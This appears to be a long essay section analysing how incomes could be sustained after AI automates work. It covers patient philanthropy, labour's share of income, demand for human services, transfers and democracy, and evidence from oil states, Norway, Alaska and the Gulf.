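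Suppose the foundation begins with 1 percent of the world's capital. Capital is worth twice a year's output in the example, so the foundation has $2.56 trillion and pays out $128 billion in the first year, or $16 per person. After 22 years, its yearly payout exceeds $80 trillion, enough to fund the whole floor if prices stay the same. By then it owns roughly an eighth of all capital. If it had instead given everything away at the start, each person would have received $320 once.

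The argument for patient giving is that a donor who waits can help many more people, as long as returns are high and the cost of helping each person stays about the same. Trammell gives another reason to expect patient funds to become important: after full automation, those who save most will eventually own most of the capital. A foundation that spends only 5 percent a year is an exceptionally heavy saver, and large investors may also earn higher returns.

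By the same reasoning, individuals who don't give come to own a growing share of the world's capital, even if nobody becomes less generous. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and earn 20 percent a year. One gives away 5 percent of their wealth at the end of each year, after returns, and the other gives nothing. After 20 years, the generous owner holds 26 percent of the pair's combined wealth.

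Paying out slowly also hurts people who need money early. In the 40 percent example, a foundation that paid out 9.2 percent would give more each year than one that paid out 5 percent for about the first 19 years. Someone who lost their wages in year two would be much better off with the first foundation.

A legal minimum payout doesn't require foundations to give any money to the poor. The 1,000 largest American foundations gave less than a third of their grant money to the populations they claimed to serve, according to a watchdog's study reported by Public News Service (2017). The Institute for Policy Studies fears that trillion-dollar foundations could give less than they earn indefinitely while gaining the influence of a nation state. It would prefer that donors follow Feeney's example and give away their fortunes in their lifetimes. Gates has promised to spend all of his foundation's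 money over the next 20 years.

### Whether donors would step in for governments

The rich may give little to poor people today because governments already support the poor, an effect economists call crowding out. If this effect is strong, cuts to public transfers would lead donors to give more to the poor.

In the experiment with books for children after a fire, participants cut their own gifts by most of the amount the experimenters gave, which supports this idea. But public spending is rarely as close a substitute for private gifts as one gift of books is for another. For example, a benefit payment doesn't replace a donation towards a new concert hall.

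Comparisons between countries show much less crowding out. According to UK Fundraising, the Charities Aid Foundation found no link between how much individuals gave and government spending, the overall tax burden, or income and corporation tax rates. Only employers' social security charges correlated with giving. The comparison covers gifts to all causes, so it could miss an effect on gifts to the poor. Still, if low public spending reliably made people more generous, total giving would probably be higher in countries where governments spend less.

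US taxes come to about a quarter of national output, while charitable gifts come to 2 percent. If tax revenue fell by a tenth, Americans would have to more than double their giving to make up the loss.

Private gifts can also reduce public revenue, because donors deduct them from their taxes. The Institute for Policy Studies estimates that the US Treasury could lose as much as $272 billion if the 32 billionaires gave the $367 billion they still owe under the Giving Pledge. At the 22 percent rate from the 2005 study, about $81 billion of the gifts would help the poor. Poor people would be worse off if the government would otherwise have spent more than 30 percent of the lost revenue on them.

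## Whether owners would buy enough human work to support everyone else

Labour's share of income can collapse without total pay falling, because the economy is growing at the same time:

total pay = labour share × output

If output grows a hundredfold while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 1 percent, total pay still rises by two thirds. If the share fell to 0.6 percent, total pay would equal today's 60 percent of world output, which is about $77 trillion, or $9,600 per person. Divided equally, that would almost cover a $10,000 floor for everyone.

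Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, puts wages in US arts, entertainment and recreation at less than 0.6 percent of national output. If the world were a hundred times richer and paid people only to perform, at roughly that share, total wages might not be far below today's. Suppose owners reinvest 90 percent of output and consume the other 10 percent, and machines do all the work of building more machines. Owners would then need to spend only 6 percent of their consumption on human work for wages to reach 0.6 percent of output.

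Whether total pay rises depends on how fast output grows and how fast labour's share of it shrinks. If output grows by 20 percent a year, total pay rises as long as labour's share shrinks by less than a sixth each year.

But whether total pay is enough to live on depends on prices. With output a hundred times larger and a labour share of 1 percent, average pay is $16,000 per person. If rents have risen in step with output, as in the earlier example, a standard of living that costs $10,000 today would cost $307,000. Expensive energy would have a similar effect.

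The total also doesn't show how wages are distributed. If a million stars took 90 percent of them, everyone else would average $1,600. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could keep labour's share of income steady while typical pay shrank relative to the economy.

Readers of Imas's essay raised a related objection, that a few rich buyers couldn't use the services of everyone else. The buyers could easily pay for those services, but they wouldn't have time to receive them all one-to-one. If 3,000 owners received all the income in a world a hundred times richer than today's, each could support 2.7 million people at $10,000 a year with about 0.6 percent of their income. But an owner who is awake 16 hours a day has about 5,800 waking hours a year, enough to occupy three full-time workers one-to-one.

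The rest would need work that takes up little of the owner's time. Trammell notes that a listener can consume a lot of labour at once by hearing a song that took years to write, played on an instrument that took years to master. A cathedral built by hand would employ even more people. Still, mass employment is much easier to imagine with many owners. If a tenth of the world's people were owners, each would have only nine non-owners to support, and teaching, care and cooking could make up much of the work.

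### Whether people tire of what machines make

Imas expects people to have enough machine-made goods at some point and to spend more on human services. Trammell shows with a simple example how powerful this effect could be. Let K be the machine-made goods each person has and L the human work each person buys:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work up to 1. But the value of one more machine-made good, 10e^(−K), shrinks quickly as the quantity of these goods, K, grows. Human work stays scarce, so it keeps its value. If prices match these values and the quantity of human work, L, stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 12 percent when K is 2, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10.

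Trammell doubts that owners would buy enough human work to support everyone else, because people keep inventing new products to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their money on singers. Today people spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. AI could invent new products much faster than people have.

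In the formula, new products raise the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide. Call that ceiling N:

satisfaction = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

If N and K both rise from 1 to 100 while L stays at 1, labour's share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. But the price of human work relative to machine-made goods doesn't change, so a worker can still buy as many of those goods as before, and the goods are better. Labour's share could therefore approach zero, as Trammell predicts, without wages falling.

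Coca-Cola is another example of new products eroding an old one's share. According to the Forethought essay, its original drink had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, even though the company could limit supply to keep the price up. Human workers would be in a weaker position, since they can't coordinate how much work they offer.

Owners who tire of ordinary goods might turn to scarce things other than human work, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and private flight paths. They might also spend on contests such as lawsuits, advertising and wars, where the aim is to have more than a rival. These can absorb large sums without employing anyone if machines do the work.

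Imas replied to Trammell that singers don't represent the whole relational sector well, and pointed to what rich people buy now. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas argues that rich people still favour human services even though they can already choose from a wide range of mass-produced goods.

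Trammell again answered that growth brings new things to buy. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income probably spent a larger share of it on servants and craftsmen than an American with an income of $40,000 does now, although the American is richer in most ways. By the same reasoning, today's billionaires may be a poor guide to how the middle class of the future will spend.

Trammell accepted that the share of spending on relational goods may have risen over the centuries, if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational. But any rise happened when no machine could examine a patient, so it doesn't show that patients prefer a human. Singers are a better test of whether people pay for a human as such, and that evidence favours Trammell's view of labour's share. It is less clear that labour's share would fall below 0.6 percent.

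### When human company costs too much time

New products could also make people value human services less than they do now, and then wages could fall to zero. Trammell's reasoning is that every service takes time, which even the very rich can't buy in unlimited amounts. Let L now be the fraction of their time that someone spends with a human performer, carer or guide:

satisfaction = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

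In this example, a consumer values an hour with a person at 1 and an hour with machine-made entertainment at N(1 − e^(−K)). Once the second value exceeds 1, the consumer wants no human services, even free ones. Trammell compares this to riders who prefer a driverless Waymo and wouldn't take an Uber with a human driver even if it were free.

One reader objected that people often want something because a human is involved, and that almost nobody would choose a future in which they were the only human. That is probably true, but people can have friends and family without paying anyone. The time argument also doesn't apply to everything. Using a hand-built chair takes no more time than using a factory chair, though it may be less comfortable, and a child has to spend time learning with either a human or a machine teacher.

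### Computers and chip rents

The history of computing seems at first to support Imas. The Stanford economist Chad Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. If demand had kept up with that growth, computers might have taken over much of the economy. Instead, their share of income has fallen because prices dropped so quickly. In the interview with Patel, Trammell called this the "pessimistic framing of Moore's law", in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it.

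But Jones explains that the share fell because computers depended on slower steps done by people. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. AGI could make that decision too, so computing might stay valuable no matter how much of it there was.

Recent prices suggest that new uses can revive demand. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year rental of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though the arrival of better chips should have made it cheaper. In November 2026, 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* reported a rise of nearly 60 percent over the past year.

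Some of this may be temporary. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributed a late-summer jump in H100 rents to companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips. Some analysts suspect tighter credit, according to 星島日報. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes falling rents and a sudden oversupply.

Total spending is more informative than the rent on one old chip. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a blog post, puts spending on AI computing at roughly $250 billion a year, or about 0.8 percent of US output. US computing capacity for AI was growing by more than 200 percent a year, faster than spending, so the average price of capacity was still falling. But Epoch AI finds that growth in spending on data centres is now a meaningful part of US output, so computing's share of the economy may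 have started to rise again.

This supports Trammell's argument that people keep finding uses for machines. But much of the spending comes from companies that use AI to write software and do other office work, so it doesn't show that anyone has given up a human nurse or teacher for a machine.

### The owners who save the most

Labour's share of income could fall even if most owners love being served by humans, because those who save the most will eventually own nearly everything, and they may buy very little human work.

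Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but he prefers that it build more data centres. Until now, such investment has also paid wages, but it would stop doing so once robots did the building.

Preferring machine-made goods to human work doesn't by itself make someone save heavily. Trammell explained that two people who tire of machine-made goods equally quickly have about the same reason to save, even if only one of them likes human therapists. The people who save the most will be those who always have another use for capital, such as exploring the universe or expanding their own minds.

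Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and earn 20 percent a year on them. The first reinvests 90 percent of their income and spends the rest on machine-made goods. The second reinvests half and spends a quarter of their income on human work.

| Years | First owner's share of their combined wealth | Human work's share of their combined income | Total paid for human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 1 |
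| 20 | 80% | 4.9% | 6.7 times as much |
| 50 | 97% | 0.7% | 117 times as much |

The owners who save most come to own almost everything, but pay still rises because the owners who like human service are also getting richer. This is therefore a strong argument that labour's share of income will fall, but only a weak one that wages will. Pay could still suffer if the savers bid up the price of land and energy, or if the people who buy human services spent their fortunes. Trammell expects owners who always want more capital to buy it from those who stop wanting more.

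Imas offered Patel several reasons why savers might not take over, the simplest being that they die. Past industrialists built libraries, left money to foundations or had children who wasted it. Patel and Trammell agreed that this kept earlier fortunes from growing forever, but future owners may live much longer. Trammell also expects more people to use trusts that stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly.

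Imas thinks people seek wealth partly to be admired and eventually buy things with it. But they can also win admiration by owning things that make money. Trammell's examples include sports teams and the rocket companies of Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. People may even compete directly to be the richest, and in principle two people doing this could drive capital's share to 100 percent.

Imas's strongest reply was that saving becomes less attractive as machines become plentiful. Suppose a robot can build 100 robots in a year, but the price of robots falls by 99 percent. An investor who started with one robot now has 100, but together they are worth only what the first one was, so the investor can't afford any more concerts than before. Owners would then have little reason to save rather than spend. Trammell accepted that this could happen, but only if nobody with a lot of money keeps wanting more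 robots. Imas had no answer to the possibility that wealth becomes so concentrated that a few people who still want more robots are enough to keep returns high.

Whether owners would buy enough human work may depend on policy as well as taste. Trammell suggests that governments could require individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as the United States already requires of foundations. That would slow the growth of savers' wealth, but it would create jobs only if they spent some of the money on human work.

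### Why non-owners could not just work for one another

People without capital could still cook, teach, build and look after each other. If owners didn't want to hire them, they could try to hire one another and do without the machines.

They would need land to do this. Bare land is cheap in some places, so they might be able to afford some at first. But a robot company might be willing to pay much more for it, because it could get at least ten times as much energy from a field as a farmer could. Crops usually store no more than 1 or 2 percent of the sunlight that reaches them as food energy, while a solar panel turns about 20 percent into electricity. The competition for land that Barnett describes could therefore make even self-sufficient people poor.

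Food isn't the only problem. People also need building materials, metal, fuel, fertiliser and medicine. A community that made all of these by hand would live roughly as people did before the Industrial Revolution. To live better than that, it would have to buy from owners, and it would need money from owners to do so. If the community doesn't save, borrow or own anything that earns income, its accounts have to balance:

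wages from owners + transfers + gifts = spending on owners' land, energy, materials and machine-made goods

The money that a cook pays a teacher doesn't appear in this equation because it stays within the community. People can provide each other with any number of lessons and meals, but doing so brings in no outside money to pay for the land under the school.

Owners could support everyone else by employing only some of them. In a town of 1,000 non-owners who each need $3,000 worth of land, energy and materials a year, 50 people could cover the whole $3 million by earning $60,000 each from owners and spending it in the town. The other 950 could live by working for their neighbours. If the cost per person rose tenfold, 500 people would need jobs with owners at the same pay.

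Cheap machines would reduce this local trade. Few people on low incomes would pay a neighbour several dollars for a meal that a machine could make for a tenth of a cent. They would be better off buying the machine-made meal, but the neighbour would lose a customer and the money would leave the town.

### How transfers could pay for human work

Transfers would bring people without capital money from outside their group, and they could spend part of it on each other's services. If everyone in the group receives $10,000 and spends a fifth of their total income on human services from other recipients, each person earns an average of $2,500 in wages. Average total income is then $12,500, of which $2,500 goes to other recipients and $10,000 to owners. If recipients spend half their income on human services, average wages equal the transfer.

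It is uncertain whether they would spend that much. In the Forethought essay's worked example, people buy no human work until their budget reaches 38 percent of the average, because machine-made goods satisfy more urgent wants. In a world a hundred times richer, a $10,000 income floor would be far below that threshold. Its recipients might still hire each other if human work were cheap, but larger payments would probably create many more jobs.

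Transfers also get around the limit on owners' time. Three thousand owners can each listen to only one therapist at a time, while billions of recipients have billions of hours a day for lessons, therapy and concerts. Taxing owners and paying non-owners could therefore increase the amount of human work that people buy, even if recipients spent a smaller share of the money on it than owners would have. Jobs would then depend on the transfers, and people would lose both their jobs and their transfers if a government stopped paying.

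### What measurements could settle

Imas proposes measuring the human premium for each part of a job, but nobody has done so yet. Such a study would be most useful if it included very rich people and let them try both the human and AI versions until the novelty wore off. Researchers would also need to ask how many hours of each service people want, because one patient who pays a fortune for ten minutes with a doctor doesn't support many doctors.

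Surveys can't measure demand for products that don't exist yet, as Patel pointed out and Imas agreed. But researchers could follow the same households as new machine services arrive, and they could already do this with driverless taxis. If riders who can choose either kind keep paying extra for a human driver, Trammell's argument about time is weaker than it looks. If they stop choosing human drivers even when those rides are much cheaper, Imas would need to show that nursing and teaching are different.

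Records of what the richest people spend, save and give away would test the argument about savers. Even small differences in saving matter. In the hundredfold example, if owners reinvested 99 percent of output instead of 90 percent, the share of their consumption they would have to spend on human work to keep total pay steady would rise from 6 percent to 60 percent.

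## Whether governments would keep paying people whose work is not needed

Public transfers could pay for an income floor and for much of the work that people without capital might do for one another, but both would end if governments stopped paying. Governments now have practical reasons to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and serve in the army. AGI would remove most of those reasons, and several writers fear that the welfare state would not survive without them.

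### Why governments might stop

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states have served people largely because they depended on them. Governments built schools when they needed skilled workers, and had to offer something in return, often political rights, when they needed a willing army and honest taxpayers. Even dictators rely on human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

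AGI would end this dependence. Governments could collect their revenue from companies that run on machines, and machines could also replace soldiers, police and civil servants. Elections might continue, but a government would lose much less by ignoring voters or taking away their rights.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or who can threaten their power. Once people do neither, they argue, schools and benefits are just a cost. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies come to provide similar shares in other rich countries,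 those countries will have begun to resemble oil states.

Transfers could make people even more vulnerable, because people would depend on the government for income instead of the government depending on their taxes. Imas told Patel that leaving people "at the mercy of the elected official" for basic needs would be dangerous, because the next person in power could cancel a UBI. Imas sees UBC as safer because people would own their shares as property.

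Drago and Laine also expect competition between countries to work against generous ones, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a UBI could fall behind one that didn't. But the growth model used earlier for capital taxes suggests that this pressure would be weak if the government paid only for an income floor, because the floor's share of output would shrink as the economy grew. If both countries started at ten times today's output, a rival that paid for no floor would have an economy only about 10 percent larger after 20 years. If the government instead took 20 percent of output every year, the rival's economy would be nearly three times as large as its own.

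### Whether elites shared power out of need or fear

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites gave ordinary people votes and welfare because they feared a revolution. The argument from need depends on a different reason, that ordinary people were useful to elites. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901.

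An elite that fears a revolt could pay people to stay calm, but it couldn't make a believable promise to keep paying them. A revolt is possible only in some years, and everyone knows that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Extending the vote to the poor makes the promise believable because they can then set taxes themselves.

The model is simple if the poor own nothing and live only on transfers. Let T be the largest yearly transfer that taxes can pay each of them, q the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year, and β the value people place on next year's income compared with this year's. When a revolt is possible, the poor value the two offers as if they were steady yearly incomes of:

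transfers only in dangerous years = T × (1 − β(1 − q))

transfers under democracy = T

Suppose the average income is $160,000, T is $80,000 and β is 0.9. A revolution would destroy three quarters of the capital, and the poor, who are 90 percent of the population, would share what was left. Each would get about $44,000 a year. If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the elite's offer to pay only in those years is worth $15,200, so the poor would rather revolt and the elite has to give them the vote. If a revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, the same offer is worth $65,600, and the elite can stay in power by paying. The second case fits Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes how Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

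An army of machines would make revolution much less attractive. If a revolt had a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, it would be worth about $440 a year to each poor person, even ignoring the punishment for failure. If revolt were a threat in one year out of ten, the elite could prevent it by paying each poor person about $2,300 in those years and nothing in the others. These payments are far below the income floor, and the elite would not have to offer the vote.

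Some evidence suggests that fear of revolution helped spread democracy. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. *Crisis without Collapse* cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that countries across Europe extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when signs of revolution increased. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite also contributed, especially to votes for women. Those motives might persist after AGI, since they don't depend on people's work being needed or on their ability to threaten a revolt.

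The model also assumes that once people have the vote, nobody can take it away, which favours the optimists. A country that was already a democracy would then keep paying after AGI even if owners had nothing to fear, because the poor majority would still set the tax. Transfers would lapse only if someone abolished democracy or made elections meaningless. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions*, the rich have a reason to try, because the poor tax them more heavily in a democracy. AGI would increase that tax bill, and soldiers who never refuse orders would make a coup easier.

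### Pensioners and disabled people

Trammell and Ho think the argument from need may be "too fatalistic". Essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work it doesn't value much, including destitute people, disabled people and especially the elderly.

Pensions are the most expensive example of governments paying people who do not work, but not the most convincing one. Pensioners vote, most of them used to work, and most workers expect to draw a pension themselves. Owners of capital, by contrast, would have little reason to expect ever to need an income floor.

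People with severe disabilities from birth are a closer comparison. Many have never had a job, and they are too few to decide elections or threaten anyone, yet rich democracies support them. But their relatives vote, and any voter could have a disabled child. The payments are usually modest. Sympathy and voters' wish to insure their own families may therefore be enough to sustain a minimum income, but probably not payments that add up to a large share of national income.

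Unlike disabled people today, people without capital would be most of the electorate. If votes still decided taxes, they wouldn't need the sympathy of capital owners to get public support.

Trammell and Ho also reply that taxpayers hold one another to the rules. That works well against a single tax evader, but it would work less well against a few dozen owners who paid most of a country's taxes and threatened to move their machines abroad together. Millions of wage earners could never organise such a threat. Still, recipients are better protected than under the "philanthropic equilibrium", in which owners could renegotiate without them, because changing a tax law requires a vote and recipients can vote.

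### The power to disrupt

People who can't stop the economy by going on strike might still be able to damage it. Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction", and that AI may spread this ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They hope a society could deliberately keep some milder form of this power in many hands, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym. They don't recommend that workers threaten the rich with biological weapons.

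Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on Trammell's essay that biological weapons endanger people far more than they endanger a state run by machines. That objection is weaker if humans stay in control of AI, because the rulers could be infected too. His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a large population capable of such damage would threaten any government, which might respond by watching people more closely or reducing their numbers.

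Blackmail is also a poor way to support a whole population, because paying one person who threatens to use a virus does not stop the next person from making the same threat. Trammell and Ho's kill switches would be more useful because they would let people halt machines without hurting anyone. But people would have to get the switches while the government still had a reason to grant them.

Drago and Laine describe research by MacInnes and colleagues on how weapons shifted the balance of power between rulers and their subjects in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to equip whole armies, and economic inequality then fell. Drones are cheap too, but Drago and Laine expect them to help governments more than rebels, especially if AI surveillance can detect a revolt before it begins.

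### Evidence from oil states

Oil brings a government a lot of money and requires few workers, so oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't depend on its citizens' work for revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, presents Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This claim is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

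Drago and Laine quote a more careful comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and each then kept the same autocrat for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman expanded its public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, down from 263.

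An income floor would not be safe just because it was cheap. Equatorial Guinea could have afforded basic health care for everyone but did not provide it. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman, which did build one, was fighting a rebellion in its Dhofar region when Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970. Drago and Laine note that rulers who pay out of fear can always return to repression, and that AI would give them less to fear.

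Two examples are too few to show how oil usually affects democracy, and political scientists disagree about it. Many studies found that countries with more oil were less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons can mistake other lasting differences between countries for an effect of oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil. In a 2008 draft, Haber and Menaldo reported that when they instead followed each country over time, they found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy.

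Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data, which begin in 1800, and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. During the 1970s, governments in developing countries took control of oil income that had gone to foreign companies. In a later review of the research, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

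These findings are mostly about dictatorships surviving, not established democracies collapsing. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That should reassure people in rich democracies but worry people who live under autocrats. However, Andersen and Ross date the start of oil's political harm to when governments gained control of the income from it. This is awkward for supporters of redistribution, because large transfers after AGI would require governments to control a great deal of income from AI.

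### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3 percent of it a year, or roughly $9,000 per person, which is close to the $10,000 floor. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) treats the fund as proof that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into public wealth, but warns that AI profits can move abroad more easily than oil.

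Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press, when it discovered oil. The state also still depends on its people's work, since most adults are employed and about 70 percent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share a windfall fairly, but not that it would do so if it no longer needed its citizens' work.

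Alaska pays its residents directly, so it is a better test of whether voters can protect a dividend. The first payment, in 1982, was $1,000. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices caused a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, and each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature could decide the amount annually, regardless of the formula in state law. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000 again, although consumer prices had more than tripled since 1982.

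Nearly every adult in Alaska received the dividend and could vote, but the state still cut it. The dividend had to compete for money with schools and other services, and the state has no personal income tax. A $1,000 cut takes a tenth of the income of someone who makes $10,000, but only a thousandth of the income of someone who makes $1 million. An income tax would have fallen more heavily on the rich. People would presumably fight harder for a dividend if it were all they had to live on, but Alaska's experience suggests that a payment isn't guaranteed to be stable just because most voters receive it.

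Alaska's fund has been safer than its dividend. The state's constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't require them to pay residents anything.

The Gulf monarchies share their oil money largely through public jobs. In Kuwait, about four in five employed citizens work for the state, while foreigners do most of the work in private companies. This is the closest existing parallel to an economy run by machines in that other people do most of the work and citizens receive an income mainly because they are citizens.

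But citizens are a small minority in several Gulf states. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so these governments can pay citizens generously at relatively little cost, and the foreigners have no claim to the money. Gulf rulers also still rely on citizens to serve in the police and army, and they worry about unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending, including 60,000 new security jobs. A ruler whose police were machines would have less reason to spend money this way.

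### Whether owners would be safer

Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that owning shares would not free people from depending on the state, because owners would be no more useful than anyone else. Machines would run the companies, and the state could give the machines orders directly. Owners would have only a legal claim to the profits, which depends on the state's willingness to enforce it. In a major war, a government could take their factories by changing the names in a database, and the machines would keep working as before.

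Borretti argues that countries that respect property do better than those that don't only because people create wealth, and people won't work hard if the state may take what they earn. If obedient machines created the wealth instead, their output wouldn't depend on who owned them.

This holds for existing machines, but somebody also has to pay for new ones. If a government seized only some companies, the remaining owners would invest less or move abroad. A government that took everything could reinvest the profits, and Trammell notes that it could let AI managers compete rather than plan the whole economy itself. Seizing everything might therefore do less economic damage than seizing a few companies.

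The oil takeovers of the 1970s are a precedent for governments taking over machines. Governments wanted the income from oil, and foreign companies could not move the oil fields. Owners of machines would find it easier to move them abroad, at least before the government acted.

Borretti recognizes that the argument depends on the rich having little political power. This is its weakest point, because the rich may be able to influence the government before it turns on them. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to think that technology billionaires rarely tried to turn their money into political power but no longer thinks this is true of all of them. Owners of AI companies could also join the government or decide who commands the government's machines.

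If Borretti is right, UBC protects people less than Imas hopes, because a state that can take a billionaire's shares can take everyone else's too. UBC would still have a practical advantage, since people keep their shares unless the government acts to take them, while a UBI stops if the legislature fails to fund it. Voters might support seizing a few billionaires' shares, but seizing everyone's would anger the whole electorate, which deters a government only if it can lose an election.

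Charity would be in danger for the same reason. Owners who lost their shares would have nothing to give, even if they had made a binding pledge. In a democracy this need not hurt the poor, since the government could distribute what it took. Senator Sanders's proposed levy on AI companies would do this with half of their stock. Under a dictatorship, people without capital could lose public transfers and private gifts at the same time. Charity would therefore be most useful where a government let the rich keep their wealth but did not support the poor.

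### What would make transfers last

Mowshowitz argues that once people have no leverage, any transfer to them is charity, even if a government pays it. But people who can vote a government out do have leverage. Mowshowitz also expects "massive wealth redistribution" if voters keep real control over capital, so the disagreement with Trammell and Ho is mostly about whether democracy would survive.

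Norway's history suggests that a country needs strong democratic institutions before the money arrives. Drago and Laine think this will be hard to achieve, since 2024 was the nineteenth year in a row in which freedom declined worldwide. Democracies would also have to stop a single leader from commanding all the machines that replaced soldiers and police. Today a president who tries to cancel an election needs the cooperation of thousands of people, who could refuse. Laws could preserve some of that protection by requiring several independent officials to approve the use of force, or by keeping humans in the police and army even if machines did the job better.

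Alaska's experience suggests that a country's constitution should guarantee the payment itself, as well as protect the fund behind it. The payment should rise automatically with the cost of living, or a legislature could cut its real value by doing nothing. These rules would not stop a government that ignored its courts, but it would have to break the law openly to cut the payment, while people could still resist.

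People also need to win these protections while governments still need their work. *Position* urges legislatures to tax AI before they lose their incentive to do so. In the interview with Patel, Imas cited Andy Hall's observation that a rise of two percentage points in unemployment can completely change politics, and pointed out that governments acted quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Slow job losses may not provoke such a response. American telephone companies took about 20 years to replace their operators after 1920, and many displaced operators ended up in worse-paid work. If AGI arrived that gradually, workers could lose most of their bargaining power before voters saw an emergency.

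It is unclear how much the public would support such payments. In early 2026, Mowshowitz shared the economist Paul Novosad's impression that the appetite for a generous welfare state seemed to be shrinking, but hoped that real abundance might reverse this. Later that year, Sanders and Trump both showed interest in giving the public a stake in AI companies, although unemployment was still low.

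## People who live outside the countries where the owners live

Votes, courts and constitutions protect a country's own citizens. Someone in Malawi can't vote for a tax on an American chip company, or sue when the US Congress cuts a payment. If most owners of AI live in the United States, China and other rich countries, about 5.5 billion people live in countries with few owners. Very little of the tax money raised in rich countries reaches them now. They receive much more from relatives who work abroad.

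### How poor countries caught up

A machine usually adds more output where machines are scarce. Suppose a rich country has ten times as much capital per worker as a poor one, their workers are equally skilled, and capital's share of income is 40 percent. Under the standard production function, one more machine adds about four times as much output in the poor country. Bad roads and unreliable electricity reduce that advantage, but it has still drawn in foreign equipment and know-how, which made local workers more productive. Trammell notes that for about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest.

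*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes how East Asian countries developed by exporting simple goods made with cheap labour, then using what they learned to make more complex ones. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to grow rice because that was what it did best, but it built factories instead. Many countries never attracted much capital. The poorest received only 4.22 percent of the world's foreign direct investment in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances*.

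Once robots do the work, cheap labour no longer attracts investment. In the growth model used earlier, where output is always A times capital, a country with a tenth as much capital per person has a tenth of the income. If both countries save the same share of their income, they grow at the same rate and the gap never closes. People in the poor country could still escape absolute poverty, provided they own the capital that is growing.

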